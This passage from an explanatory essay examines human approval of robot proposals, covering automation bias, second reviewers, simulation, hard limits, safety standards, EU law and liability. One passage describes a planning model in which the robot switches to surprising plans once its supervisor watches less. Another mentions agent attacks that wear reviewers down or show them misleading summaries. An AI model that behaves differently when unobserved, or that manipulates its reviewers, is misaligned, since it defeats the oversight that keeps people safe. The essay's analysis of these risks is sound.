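A system can also watch for signs that someone is relying on it too much. In *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration*, Okamura and Yamada (2020) tested this with 116 people who used a simulated drone to look for potholes at up to 30 checkpoints. At each one, participants could use the drone's automatic inspection or examine the road image themselves. The automatic inspection was right 90% of the time in good weather but only 50% in bad weather. The researchers designed the images so that people checking them on their own would be right more than 75% of the time on average.

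An indicator on the screen always showed how reliable the automatic inspection was, but participants who received no other warning kept using automatic inspection in bad weather. The software gave the other groups a cue if they chose automatic inspection in bad weather and had already done so at one of the previous two checkpoints. Each group's cue was either a red warning sign, a falling tone, a cartoon drone with expressive eyes, or the message "This choice might not be a good idea."

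The cues significantly changed people's choices, although only one of the four groups had a significantly higher d′ than the group without cues. The cues take little time, since a visual cue lasted two seconds and appeared only when the software detected over-trust.

The method works only if the software can detect that it has become less reliable. Bad weather is easy to detect, but a robot's wrong estimate of its own grip won't trigger a warning. The robot could still respond to the operator's behaviour, for example by asking a question after the operator has approved three proposals, each too quickly to have read it.

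Some designs instead use trust to reduce checking. *Trust-Aware Planning* (Zahedi, Verma et al., 2023) models a supervisor who watches the robot less often as trust rises. The robot can begin with plans the supervisor expects, even if they are less efficient, and switch to more efficient but surprising plans once the supervisor is less likely to watch or intervene. This works well if the robot understands the task correctly, as the model assumes. If it doesn't, the supervisor is least likely to be watching when the robot does something unexpected.

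### A second reviewer

If two people each catch 80% of bad proposals independently, they catch 1 − 0.2², or 96%, between them. But each may check less carefully because the other is there. If both fall to 50%, they catch only 75% together, less than the 80% one careful person would catch. In this example, a second reviewer helps only if each person still catches more than about 55% alone.

Two careful reviewers can also miss the same bad proposals. Suppose that 10% of bad proposals look good on the screen to both reviewers, and each reviewer catches eight-ninths of the rest. Each catches 80% overall, but together they catch about 89%, rather than the 96% they would catch if their misses were independent.

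*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review of earlier studies, concludes that automation bias affects teams as well as individuals. A second reviewer should therefore decide without seeing the first reviewer's answer, preferably using a different camera or data source. A second review doubles the staff time, so it makes most sense for irreversible actions.

### Giving the operator something to examine

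All these measures encourage an operator to check, but some bad plans look fine even after a long inspection. A simulation can reveal a hidden problem, such as an arm that hits the table in three runs out of 50.

The simulation has to differ from the planner's model to reveal errors in that model. If the robot's model puts a container three centimetres from its real position, a simulation with the same model will show a perfect grasp. Engineers can vary the object's position between runs, or build the simulation from a separate scan. The screen should show the failed runs as well as the overall result, because an operator might follow a green "simulation passed" label without thinking, as with any other recommendation.

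NASA's Perseverance rover drove 210 metres across Mars on 8 December 2025 and 246 metres on 10 December, along routes that Anthropic's AI model Claude had planned. According to NASA JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026), the model used images from orbit and terrain slope data to identify hazards and set waypoints. Engineers then ran the drive commands through a "digital twin", a virtual replica of the rover, and checked more than 500,000 variables before sending them to Mars.

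JPL's account describes the routes as made without input from human route planners and doesn't mention any changes to them. Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* reports that JPL's engineers reviewed the plans and found they needed only minor changes. One part of the route passed through a narrow corridor with sand ripples on either side. The rover drivers divided that part more precisely because they had ground-level pictures, which the model hadn't seen, that showed the ripples more clearly.

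The drivers could improve the plan because they had evidence the planner lacked. A simulation based only on orbital images would presumably have missed the same detail. Sand is also a serious hazard, and the Spirit rover has been stuck in it since 2009.

Both drives succeeded, but we can't tell from them how often reviewers would catch a serious mistake. The claim that the changes were minor also comes from Anthropic, which developed the model. Anthropic says the engineers estimate that this approach will halve planning time, which would be a benefit as long as it doesn't also shorten the review.

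Reviewers can also learn from what a robot does after they approve a task. NASA describes a visualization that shows rover planners why Perseverance chose one path over others during a drive. The visualization comes too late to stop a bad drive, but it could help planners predict what the rover will do next time.

### One proposal from start to finish

The following example combines several of these measures and uses invented times. A robot arm proposes to lift a sealed container of radioactive liquid from a bench, carry it under a pipe and put it on a shelf. Two clips hold the lid shut, and one of them is open. The robot's model of the container doesn't include the clips.

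| Step | What happens | Time added |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed limits | Software rejects the plan if it is too fast, uses too much force or enters a closed area | Under 1 s |
| Operator's own judgement | The operator looks at two camera views and notes how the job is most likely to go wrong, without seeing the risk value | 40 s |
| Simulation | Meanwhile, the software runs the plan 50 times with the container and pipe in slightly different places | 20 s of extra waiting |
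| Comparison | The operator reads the plan and its risk value, and watches a failed run | 30 s |
| Decision | The operator accepts, refuses or adds a requirement | 5 s |

The operator notices the open clip on camera and writes "lid may come off". In the simulation, the arm drops the container once in 50 runs, but the lid always stays on because the simulated lid can't open. The screen shows a 2% risk of a drop and nothing for the lid. An operator who saw this low number first might have approved the plan without looking at the clips. This operator refuses it and requires both clips to be closed before the arm lifts anything.

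The review takes just over a minute and a half, and the new plan must be reviewed too. If a spill would be irreversible, a second reviewer could independently repeat the operator's steps in about 75 seconds. Planting a bad proposal after every 50 real ones would add about two seconds per proposal on average.

Suppose that 1% of proposals are bad, and that a ten-second glance catches 30% of them while the full review catches 60%. For every 333 proposals, the full review would then catch one more bad one and take almost eight hours longer in total. That time is well spent if a bad proposal would spill radioactive liquid, but not if it would only knock over an empty box. Asking only about the riskiest plans would reduce the time spent on review. The detection rates are guesses, because nobody seems to have tested this combination of measures, and their benefits may overlap.

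### Limits that no approval can override

Some people would draw a more pessimistic conclusion from this research, that operators will eventually stop looking for bad proposals if these are rare, whatever their training. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* supports this view. It concludes that training and instructions can't prevent automation bias, that simple practice can't overcome complacency, and that both affect experts too. On this view, a robot's safety should rest on hard limits, such as a maximum speed, a closed area, or a switch that cuts the power when someone opens a gate.

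Boredom doesn't weaken a hard limit, which works the same way on the ten-thousandth proposal as on the first, and a persuasive display can't win an exception to it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites work by Google DeepMind that anticipates attacks on software agents in which reviewers are worn down with requests or shown a harmless-looking summary. These tactics could work on an operator, but they wouldn't move the boundary of a closed area.

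Bahner and colleagues reduced one kind of error through training, so training can help even if it doesn't prevent every error. But a reduction may not be enough when a single mistake could kill someone. Robotics researchers usually recommend limits on the robot as well as human supervision. *Vision-Language Models Are Joint Denoisers in Robotic Action Generation* (2026), for example, recommends workspace constraints and emergency stops alongside supervision.

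A fixed limit can't take account of why someone wants the job done. A rule that keeps the robot's arm ten centimetres from every pipe is sensible when the arm is carrying a container, but it makes repairing a pipe impossible. A 7.3% chance of a failed dive may be acceptable for a once-in-a-decade eruption but not for a routine survey. If engineers set limits strict enough to block every bad plan, the robot can't do much useful work, but if they leave room for exceptional jobs, some bad plans will fit within the limits on ordinary days.

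Hard limits make sense for harms that no job could justify, and approval makes sense for risks that depend on the job. According to the *Singapore Consensus*, OpenAI's Operator, a software agent, used both. It asked for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences, required active supervision on sensitive sites such as email, and refused high-risk tasks. A robot could ask before lifting a container, require the operator to watch as it passes a pipe, and refuse to enter a room with a person inside.

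Hard limits make the operator's remaining task harder by making bad proposals rarer. Suppose the limits block eight of the ten bad proposals in every 1,000. The operator now sees only two among 992 and has even less reason to expect one. If the detection rate falls from 50% to 20%, an average of 1.6 bad proposals still get through, compared with five without the limits. The limits are clearly worth having, but the operator catches far fewer bad proposals than before, which strengthens the case for planted tests.

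The limits also depend on the robot's sensors. A rule against moving near people doesn't protect someone behind a cabinet if the robot fails to detect them, whereas a locked gate would keep that person out. If a job requires a different limit, someone should change it before work begins, when there is time to consider the consequences, because an operator with a half-finished job and an "accept" button in front of them is poorly placed to weigh them.

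## Who may accept the risk, and who answers for the harm?

Suppose a home robot offers to bring its owner a cup of hot tea. The shortest route passes an armchair where a visitor is reading. The screen shows a 0.5% risk of a spill, and the owner taps "accept". If the robot stumbles next to the armchair, the tea may land on the visitor, who never saw the screen.

Three people matter here, and they may all be different:

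| | Home robot | Nuclear site |
|---|---|---|
| Approves the proposal | The owner | The remote operator |
| Is in danger | The visitor | A worker who enters the room later |
| May have to pay for the harm | The manufacturer, the owner or both | The company that runs the site |

An ocean scientist who risks the institute's own underwater vehicle nearly fills all three roles, but the owner of the home robot clearly doesn't.

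### What the owner's approval can settle

The owner can accept the risk of a stained carpet, a broken cup or a burn to their own hand, but may not be entitled to accept the risk of a burn to somebody else. The risk value on the screen doesn't distinguish between harm to the owner and harm to others.

Suppose, in invented units, that the owner gains 1 by not having to get up, a stained carpet is a loss of 20, and a burn to the visitor is a loss of 5,000. The chance of a spill is 0.005, and one spill in ten reaches the visitor. The expected loss from the carpet is 0.005 × 20, or 0.1, which is less than the gain, so an owner who thinks only of the carpet will accept the risk. Counting the visitor's burn adds an expected loss of 0.0005 × 5,000, or 2.5, so the owner should refuse.

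Still, people impose small risks on each other all the time. A host who carries tea past a guest doesn't ask for permission, and few guests would expect to be asked. If the robot spills no more often than a careful host, there seems little reason to require special consent. But the guest knows roughly how a person with a full cup behaves, and can move an elbow in time. A robot's movements are harder to predict, and its spill rate may be much higher.

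The owner could ask the visitor to accept the risk. That works if the visitor is an adult, is awake, and has some idea of how often the robot drops things. A toddler on the carpet can't consent, and a guest may agree only out of politeness. Usually it would be better for the owner to refuse the proposal and require a lid on the cup or a route behind the sofa, because the visitor then has much less risk to accept.

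### Safety standards start with the designer

ISO 12100, the general international standard for machine safety, puts the designer's duties in a fixed order. For the tea, they might look like this:

1. **Design.** The robot carries drinks only in a closed cup and at a drinkable temperature.
2. **Safeguards.** A sensor stops the robot when somebody comes too close.
3. **Information.** The manual and the warnings tell the owner about the residual risk.

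The standard separately treats measures taken by the machine's user, such as training, supervision and permit-to-work systems, in which a supervisor signs a form before a dangerous job begins. Approving a robot's proposal is much like signing a permit. It adds to the designer's three steps but can't replace any of them, so a manufacturer who leaves out the lid because "the owner will be asked" has skipped the first step.

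ISO standards are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding. From 20 January 2027, however, the EU's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, will require manufacturers to follow the same order. They must first eliminate hazards or minimise risks by design, then add protective measures, and then inform users of the risks that remain.

Two more specific standards apply this approach to robots. ISO 10218 covers industrial robots, with one part for the robot itself and another for the complete installation. The 2025 edition incorporates ISO's rules for people working next to robots, previously published separately, which include limits on contact force and pressure. It also makes the requirements for safety-related control functions more explicit and adds cybersecurity requirements where an attack could make the robot dangerous. It refers to collaborative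 *applications* instead of collaborative robots, because the same arm may be harmless with a sponge and dangerous with a knife. The company that installs the robot therefore has to assess the whole job, including the tool and the workpiece. An operator who later accepts a proposal cannot change the contact limits.

The 2014 edition of ISO 13482, a standard for personal care robots, covers mobile servant robots, which would include a robot that brings tea. ISO has since been revising the standard to cover service robots more generally. Three of the hazards listed in the 2014 edition are especially relevant to the visitor: wrong decisions by the robot, navigation errors, and people's failure to notice the robot. The manufacturer has to deal with all three before the owner sees a proposal.

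These standards leave the operator a fairly small decision, but they don't specify how serious a residual risk a single operator may accept.

### Graver risks go to higher authorities

The US military has a formal answer. MIL-STD-882E, the Defense Department's standard for system safety, grades each hazard by severity and probability. A catastrophic accident could kill someone, a critical one could leave someone with a permanent partial disability, a marginal one could cost someone at least a day of work, and a negligible one would do less than that. The combination gives one of four risk levels:

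| Probability | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

A hazard that could kill someone never falls below medium, however improbable it is, unless the engineers eliminate it altogether.

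According to AcqNotes, a reference site on US defence procurement, the standard relies on a separate Defense Department instruction to determine who may accept each level of risk. The 2013 version of that instruction gave this authority to acquisition officials, not to the soldier at the console. The manager of a programme could accept low and medium risks. Serious risks went to the program executive officer, who oversees a group of programmes, and high risks to the component acquisition executive, a top procurement official in a service such as the Army.

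In the excerpt AcqNotes quotes, the standard requires a user representative to agree formally before anyone accepts a serious or high risk. If accident reports later show that a hazard is worse than people thought, the authorities must also accept the revised risk. The approval loop for a home robot has no equivalent requirements. Nobody represents the visitor, and an owner who accepted a 0.5% risk last year may never learn that the real figure is 3%.

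The military procedure can't replace the operator's approval, because it applies to a system in a certain configuration and environment, and no senior official could review every lift. The two could work together if a senior manager at a nuclear site accepted the risk of one class of job, such as carrying sealed containers through an empty room, and the operator then approved individual jobs within that class. If a worker walked into the room, the manager's acceptance would no longer cover the job, and the operator couldn't extend it.

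This would also help when a planner requests a higher risk bound, as in the eruption example. If the expedition leader were the only person who could approve the request, a tired scientist couldn't agree to it just to end the conversation.

### What the EU AI Act requires of human oversight

The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties on AI systems that it classifies as high-risk. Human oversight is one of these duties, and the European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the text as amended in July 2026. Providers have to design such a system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge of oversight must be able to:

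- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it;
- remain aware that they may rely on its output too much, which the article calls automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse its output, or decide not to use it at all;
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar, so that it halts in a safe state.

A robot that waits for approval lets its operator reject the plan before every job. The operator would still need a way to stop the robot after accepting a plan, because they may see a problem only once the arm is moving.

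Automation bias is the only cognitive bias that the Act names, but the requirement is rather weak because providers only have to enable people to *remain aware* of it. In the student flight experiment, people knew that the computer could be wrong and usually followed its bad advice anyway. An operator who understands automation bias could likewise still approve a bad proposal.

It is also unclear how an inspector should check compliance. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) argues that it is still hard to define when oversight is "effective" or when a person understands a system's limits well enough. For a robot, a reasonable measure would be the share of planted bad proposals that operators refuse, but Article 14 sets no minimum share. It requires two people to confirm a result separately only for remote biometric identification, with some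 exceptions.

### Which robots does Article 14 cover?

An AI system is high-risk if it is a safety component of a product, or the product itself, and certain EU safety laws both cover that product and require an outside body to assess it.

The software that estimates a robot's risk could well be a safety component. The definition, which the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) clarified, covers components meant to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, as well as components whose failure endangers people or property. The software may therefore meet the second part of the definition even if its manufacturer describes it as a convenience.

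Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), software that makes a household gas appliance burn more efficiently is a safety component if its failure could cause a fire or produce carbon monoxide, even though it has no safety purpose. By the same reasoning, software that plans a route for carrying hot tea could be a safety component if its failure could scald somebody. The guidelines add that many consumer products, such as smart home appliances, won't meet both conditions for high-risk classification.

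The 2026 regulation, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, also postponed the high-risk duties, partly because the technical standards were late:

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation, which replaces a directive from 2006 |
| 2 December 2027 | The AI Act's high-risk duties for listed uses, such as recruitment |
| 2 August 2028 | The AI Act's high-risk duties for AI in regulated products |
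| By 2 August 2028 | New AI requirements within the Machinery Regulation |

As of December 2026, no robot manufacturer has to comply with Article 14 yet. If a company sells the first unit of a high-risk system before the deadline, the European Union also allows it to keep selling that system afterward without meeting the new duties, unless it significantly changes the design. A company that put a home robot on sale in July 2028 could keep selling it for years under this exception.

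The Omnibus postponed the duties for machinery and also moved the Machinery Regulation to a part of the Act's list where most of the Act, including Article 14, doesn't apply directly. Instead, the Commission has to write matching requirements into the Machinery Regulation. Until it does, nobody can say exactly what oversight the law will require for an industrial robot.

The aim was to spare manufacturers two overlapping sets of rules. *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, an opinion piece from Social Europe, objects that this leaves a gap until 2028. It describes a forklift whose AI fails to recognise a pedestrian and doesn't brake, and argues that responsibility should stay with those who design, make and deploy the system, since the driver can't inspect it. The objection is fair, but a few of the Machinery Regulation's requirements already address autonomous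 machines, so the claim that it has no equivalent AI-specific duties needs some qualification.

### What the Machinery Regulation adds

The regulation distinguishes the *operator*, who runs or maintains a machine, from the *exposed person*, who is anyone in the danger zone. The visitor in the armchair is an exposed person. Several requirements in the European Union's text limit what an operator's approval can do to such a person:

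| Requirement | What it means for an approval step |
|---|---|
| Foreseeable human errors during operation must not lead to hazardous situations | A careless tap on "accept" shouldn't be enough to cause an accident |
| Operators must not be able to change settings or rules if this could lead to a hazardous situation | Accepting a higher risk can't switch off a safety limit |
| The operator must be able to check that nobody is in the danger zone, or the machine must not start while someone is there | If neither is possible, the machine must give a warning and people must have time to get away or stop it |
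| An autonomous machine must, where relevant, explain what it is going to do and why | The proposal has to make sense to the operator |
| Designers should avoid a work rate set by the machine and monitoring that needs long concentration | A stream of proposals every ten seconds would be hard to justify |

The first requirement matters most here. Given the many experiments on automation bias, a manufacturer can hardly claim that an inattentive approval is unforeseeable. If the robot is safe only when the operator reads every proposal carefully, its design probably doesn't meet that requirement. The regulation does allow for objectives that current technology can't fully meet, but the manufacturer must still get as close as possible.

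It also requires certain autonomous machines to be able to record data about their software's safety decisions and keep the data for a year. The data is kept only so that manufacturers can prove compliance if a national authority asks them to. This provision gives the forklift driver and the pedestrian no right to see the data.

The regulation may not cover the tea robot. It exempts household appliances for domestic use if EU rules on electrical or radio equipment cover them, and a home robot may count as a household appliance. The same robot built for hotels would not be exempt. A wireless home robot could still be high-risk under the AI Act through the rules on radio equipment, and Article 14, on oversight, would then apply to it directly from August 2028. That would be odd, because the article would apply only indirectly to a robot that welds cars.

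Even then, the owner would have few duties. The AI Act requires an organisation that uses a high-risk system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, but this duty doesn't apply to someone who uses a system privately. So nobody has to train the owner, and the visitor has to rely on how well the manufacturer designed the robot.

### Who pays for the burn?

The rules so far concern what manufacturers must do before an accident. The EU's Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, covers compensation afterwards. It applies to products, including software, that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. The visitor would have to prove only that the robot was defective and that the defect caused the burn, not that the manufacturer was careless.

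Under the directive, if a defect and the owner's carelessness together cause the visitor's burn, the manufacturer still owes the visitor full compensation, though national law may let it recover some of the money from the owner. A court can reduce the owner's compensation if the same combination burns the owner. A manufacturer can't exclude its liability by contract, so even the person who taps "accept" doesn't waive their claim.

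Liability is harder to establish when the robot has no defect. Suppose the robot spills 0.5% of drinks, as the manufacturer disclosed, and a court finds that rate acceptable. The visitor would then probably have to show that the owner was negligent. If the owner checked the route and reasonably expected no trouble, the visitor may receive nothing, even though two other parties knew about the risk and went ahead. Compulsory insurance could close this gap, as it does for cars in many countries.

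### The nearest human takes the blame

Apart from any legal liability, colleagues, employers and newspapers also decide whom to blame for harm, and they often start with the person closest to the controls. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that this person tends to absorb the blame for failures they could barely control. The title compares the human operator of an automated system to the front of a car, which crumples to protect the people inside. The damage to the operator's reputation protects the technology and the companies behind it.

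One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water escaped from the reactor. The valve's light on the control panel went out, which meant only that the system had sent the command to close, but the operators thought the valve had closed. Other readings suggested that there was too much water in the reactor, so the operators cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the core melted.

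A presidential commission called the operators' actions the major factor in turning a minor incident into a serious accident. It also traced those actions to poor training, unclear procedures and the design of the control room. A valve of this kind had stuck open at another plant 18 months earlier, but the lesson hadn't reached the operators. Many people nevertheless remember the accident as a case of human error.

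A robot's approval screen could easily repeat the problem with the light, because an animation like Valkyrie's shows only the planned movement. If the container falls, the log will contain the operator's name next to "accepted", but it may contain nothing about the engineer who omitted the lid's clips from the robot's model.

Some operators are careless. To judge one fairly, an investigator would have to ask what a careful person could have caught with the same screen and the same time. Suppose that 100 proposals are bad, and that 60 of them have a fault an operator could notice. A careful operator catches 48, so 52 bad proposals get through. The operator on duty catches only 30, so 70 get through. Inattention accounts for 18 of those 70, about a quarter, but the log records all 70 as the operator's errors.

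### Does oversight excuse bad machines?

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) reviews 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. Green argues that people mostly can't do what these policies expect of them. He concludes that the policies legitimise flawed systems, because an agency can point to the human reviewer instead of fixing the algorithm or no longer using it.

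Suppose a robot's planner is wrong 10% of the time, which makes it unfit to handle radioactive liquid alone. Its manufacturer adds an "accept" button, and the robot looks acceptable because a trained person approves every job. If that person catches half of the bad proposals, about 5% of the original proposals are bad and still go ahead. The robot is safer with the button, but people may also let it into a building because of the button when they would otherwise have refused.

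Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm before it does so, and to show evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public should then be able to review and reject the case. A nuclear regulator could ask for operators' measured detection rate before licensing a robot. The manufacturer would currently have nothing to submit, because nobody seems to have measured that rate for the approval loop.

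His argument doesn't fully apply to robots. Government algorithms often make contested judgements about people, such as who is likely to commit a crime, and a better test wouldn't settle those disputes. It is much easier to establish whether a robot dropped the container. Institutions can also approve things out of habit, so moving the decision up to a committee doesn't solve the problem by itself.

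### When a named approver helps

Supporters of approval can reply that removing the operator would make blame harder to assign. If a robot chooses its own plan and spills the tea, the manufacturer can blame the owner's settings, the owner can blame the software, and the software company can blame the camera. With an operator, an investigation can start with a named person who had the power to refuse. That person also has a reason to check the plan, and pilots who already felt accountable checked the automation more.

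The reply is good if several conditions hold. The operator must really be able to refuse. An operator who has to finish forty jobs by noon, or who gets a warning for every refusal, can refuse only in theory. The operator must also be able to do nothing, with the robot in a safe state while the operator thinks.

The operator also needs enough time and evidence to tell a bad proposal from a good one. Otherwise, the approval shows little more than who was on duty. A site could test this by planting bad proposals. If careful operators miss nearly all of one kind, such as those based on a wrong estimate of grip, the manufacturer should remain responsible for them.

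The records have to cover more than the operator's answer. An investigator would need the exact screen, the alternatives on offer, the time available, the software version, and any earlier reports of the same fault. With these, responsibility can go to whoever had control of the part that failed:

| What the records show | Who should mainly answer for it |
|---|---|
| The screen said 0.5%, but the manufacturer's own tests showed 5% | The manufacturer |
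| The employer allowed ten seconds for each review | The employer |
| A supervisor ordered the job despite a closed area | The supervisor |
| The camera clearly showed a person in the way, and the operator had time to look | The operator |

More than one row may apply to the same accident, and the operator's approval shouldn't cancel the others. People who were in danger should be able to get the records too, because they had no part in the decision and may have the strongest reason to question it.

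Finally, the operator must have the authority to accept that particular risk. An operator with plenty of time, clear information on the screen and complete freedom to refuse may still have no right to risk another person's safety. A nuclear site can deal with this through its chain of command and its rules for workers. A home has neither, so the manufacturer must make the robot safe enough for visitors before the owner is asked to accept any risk.
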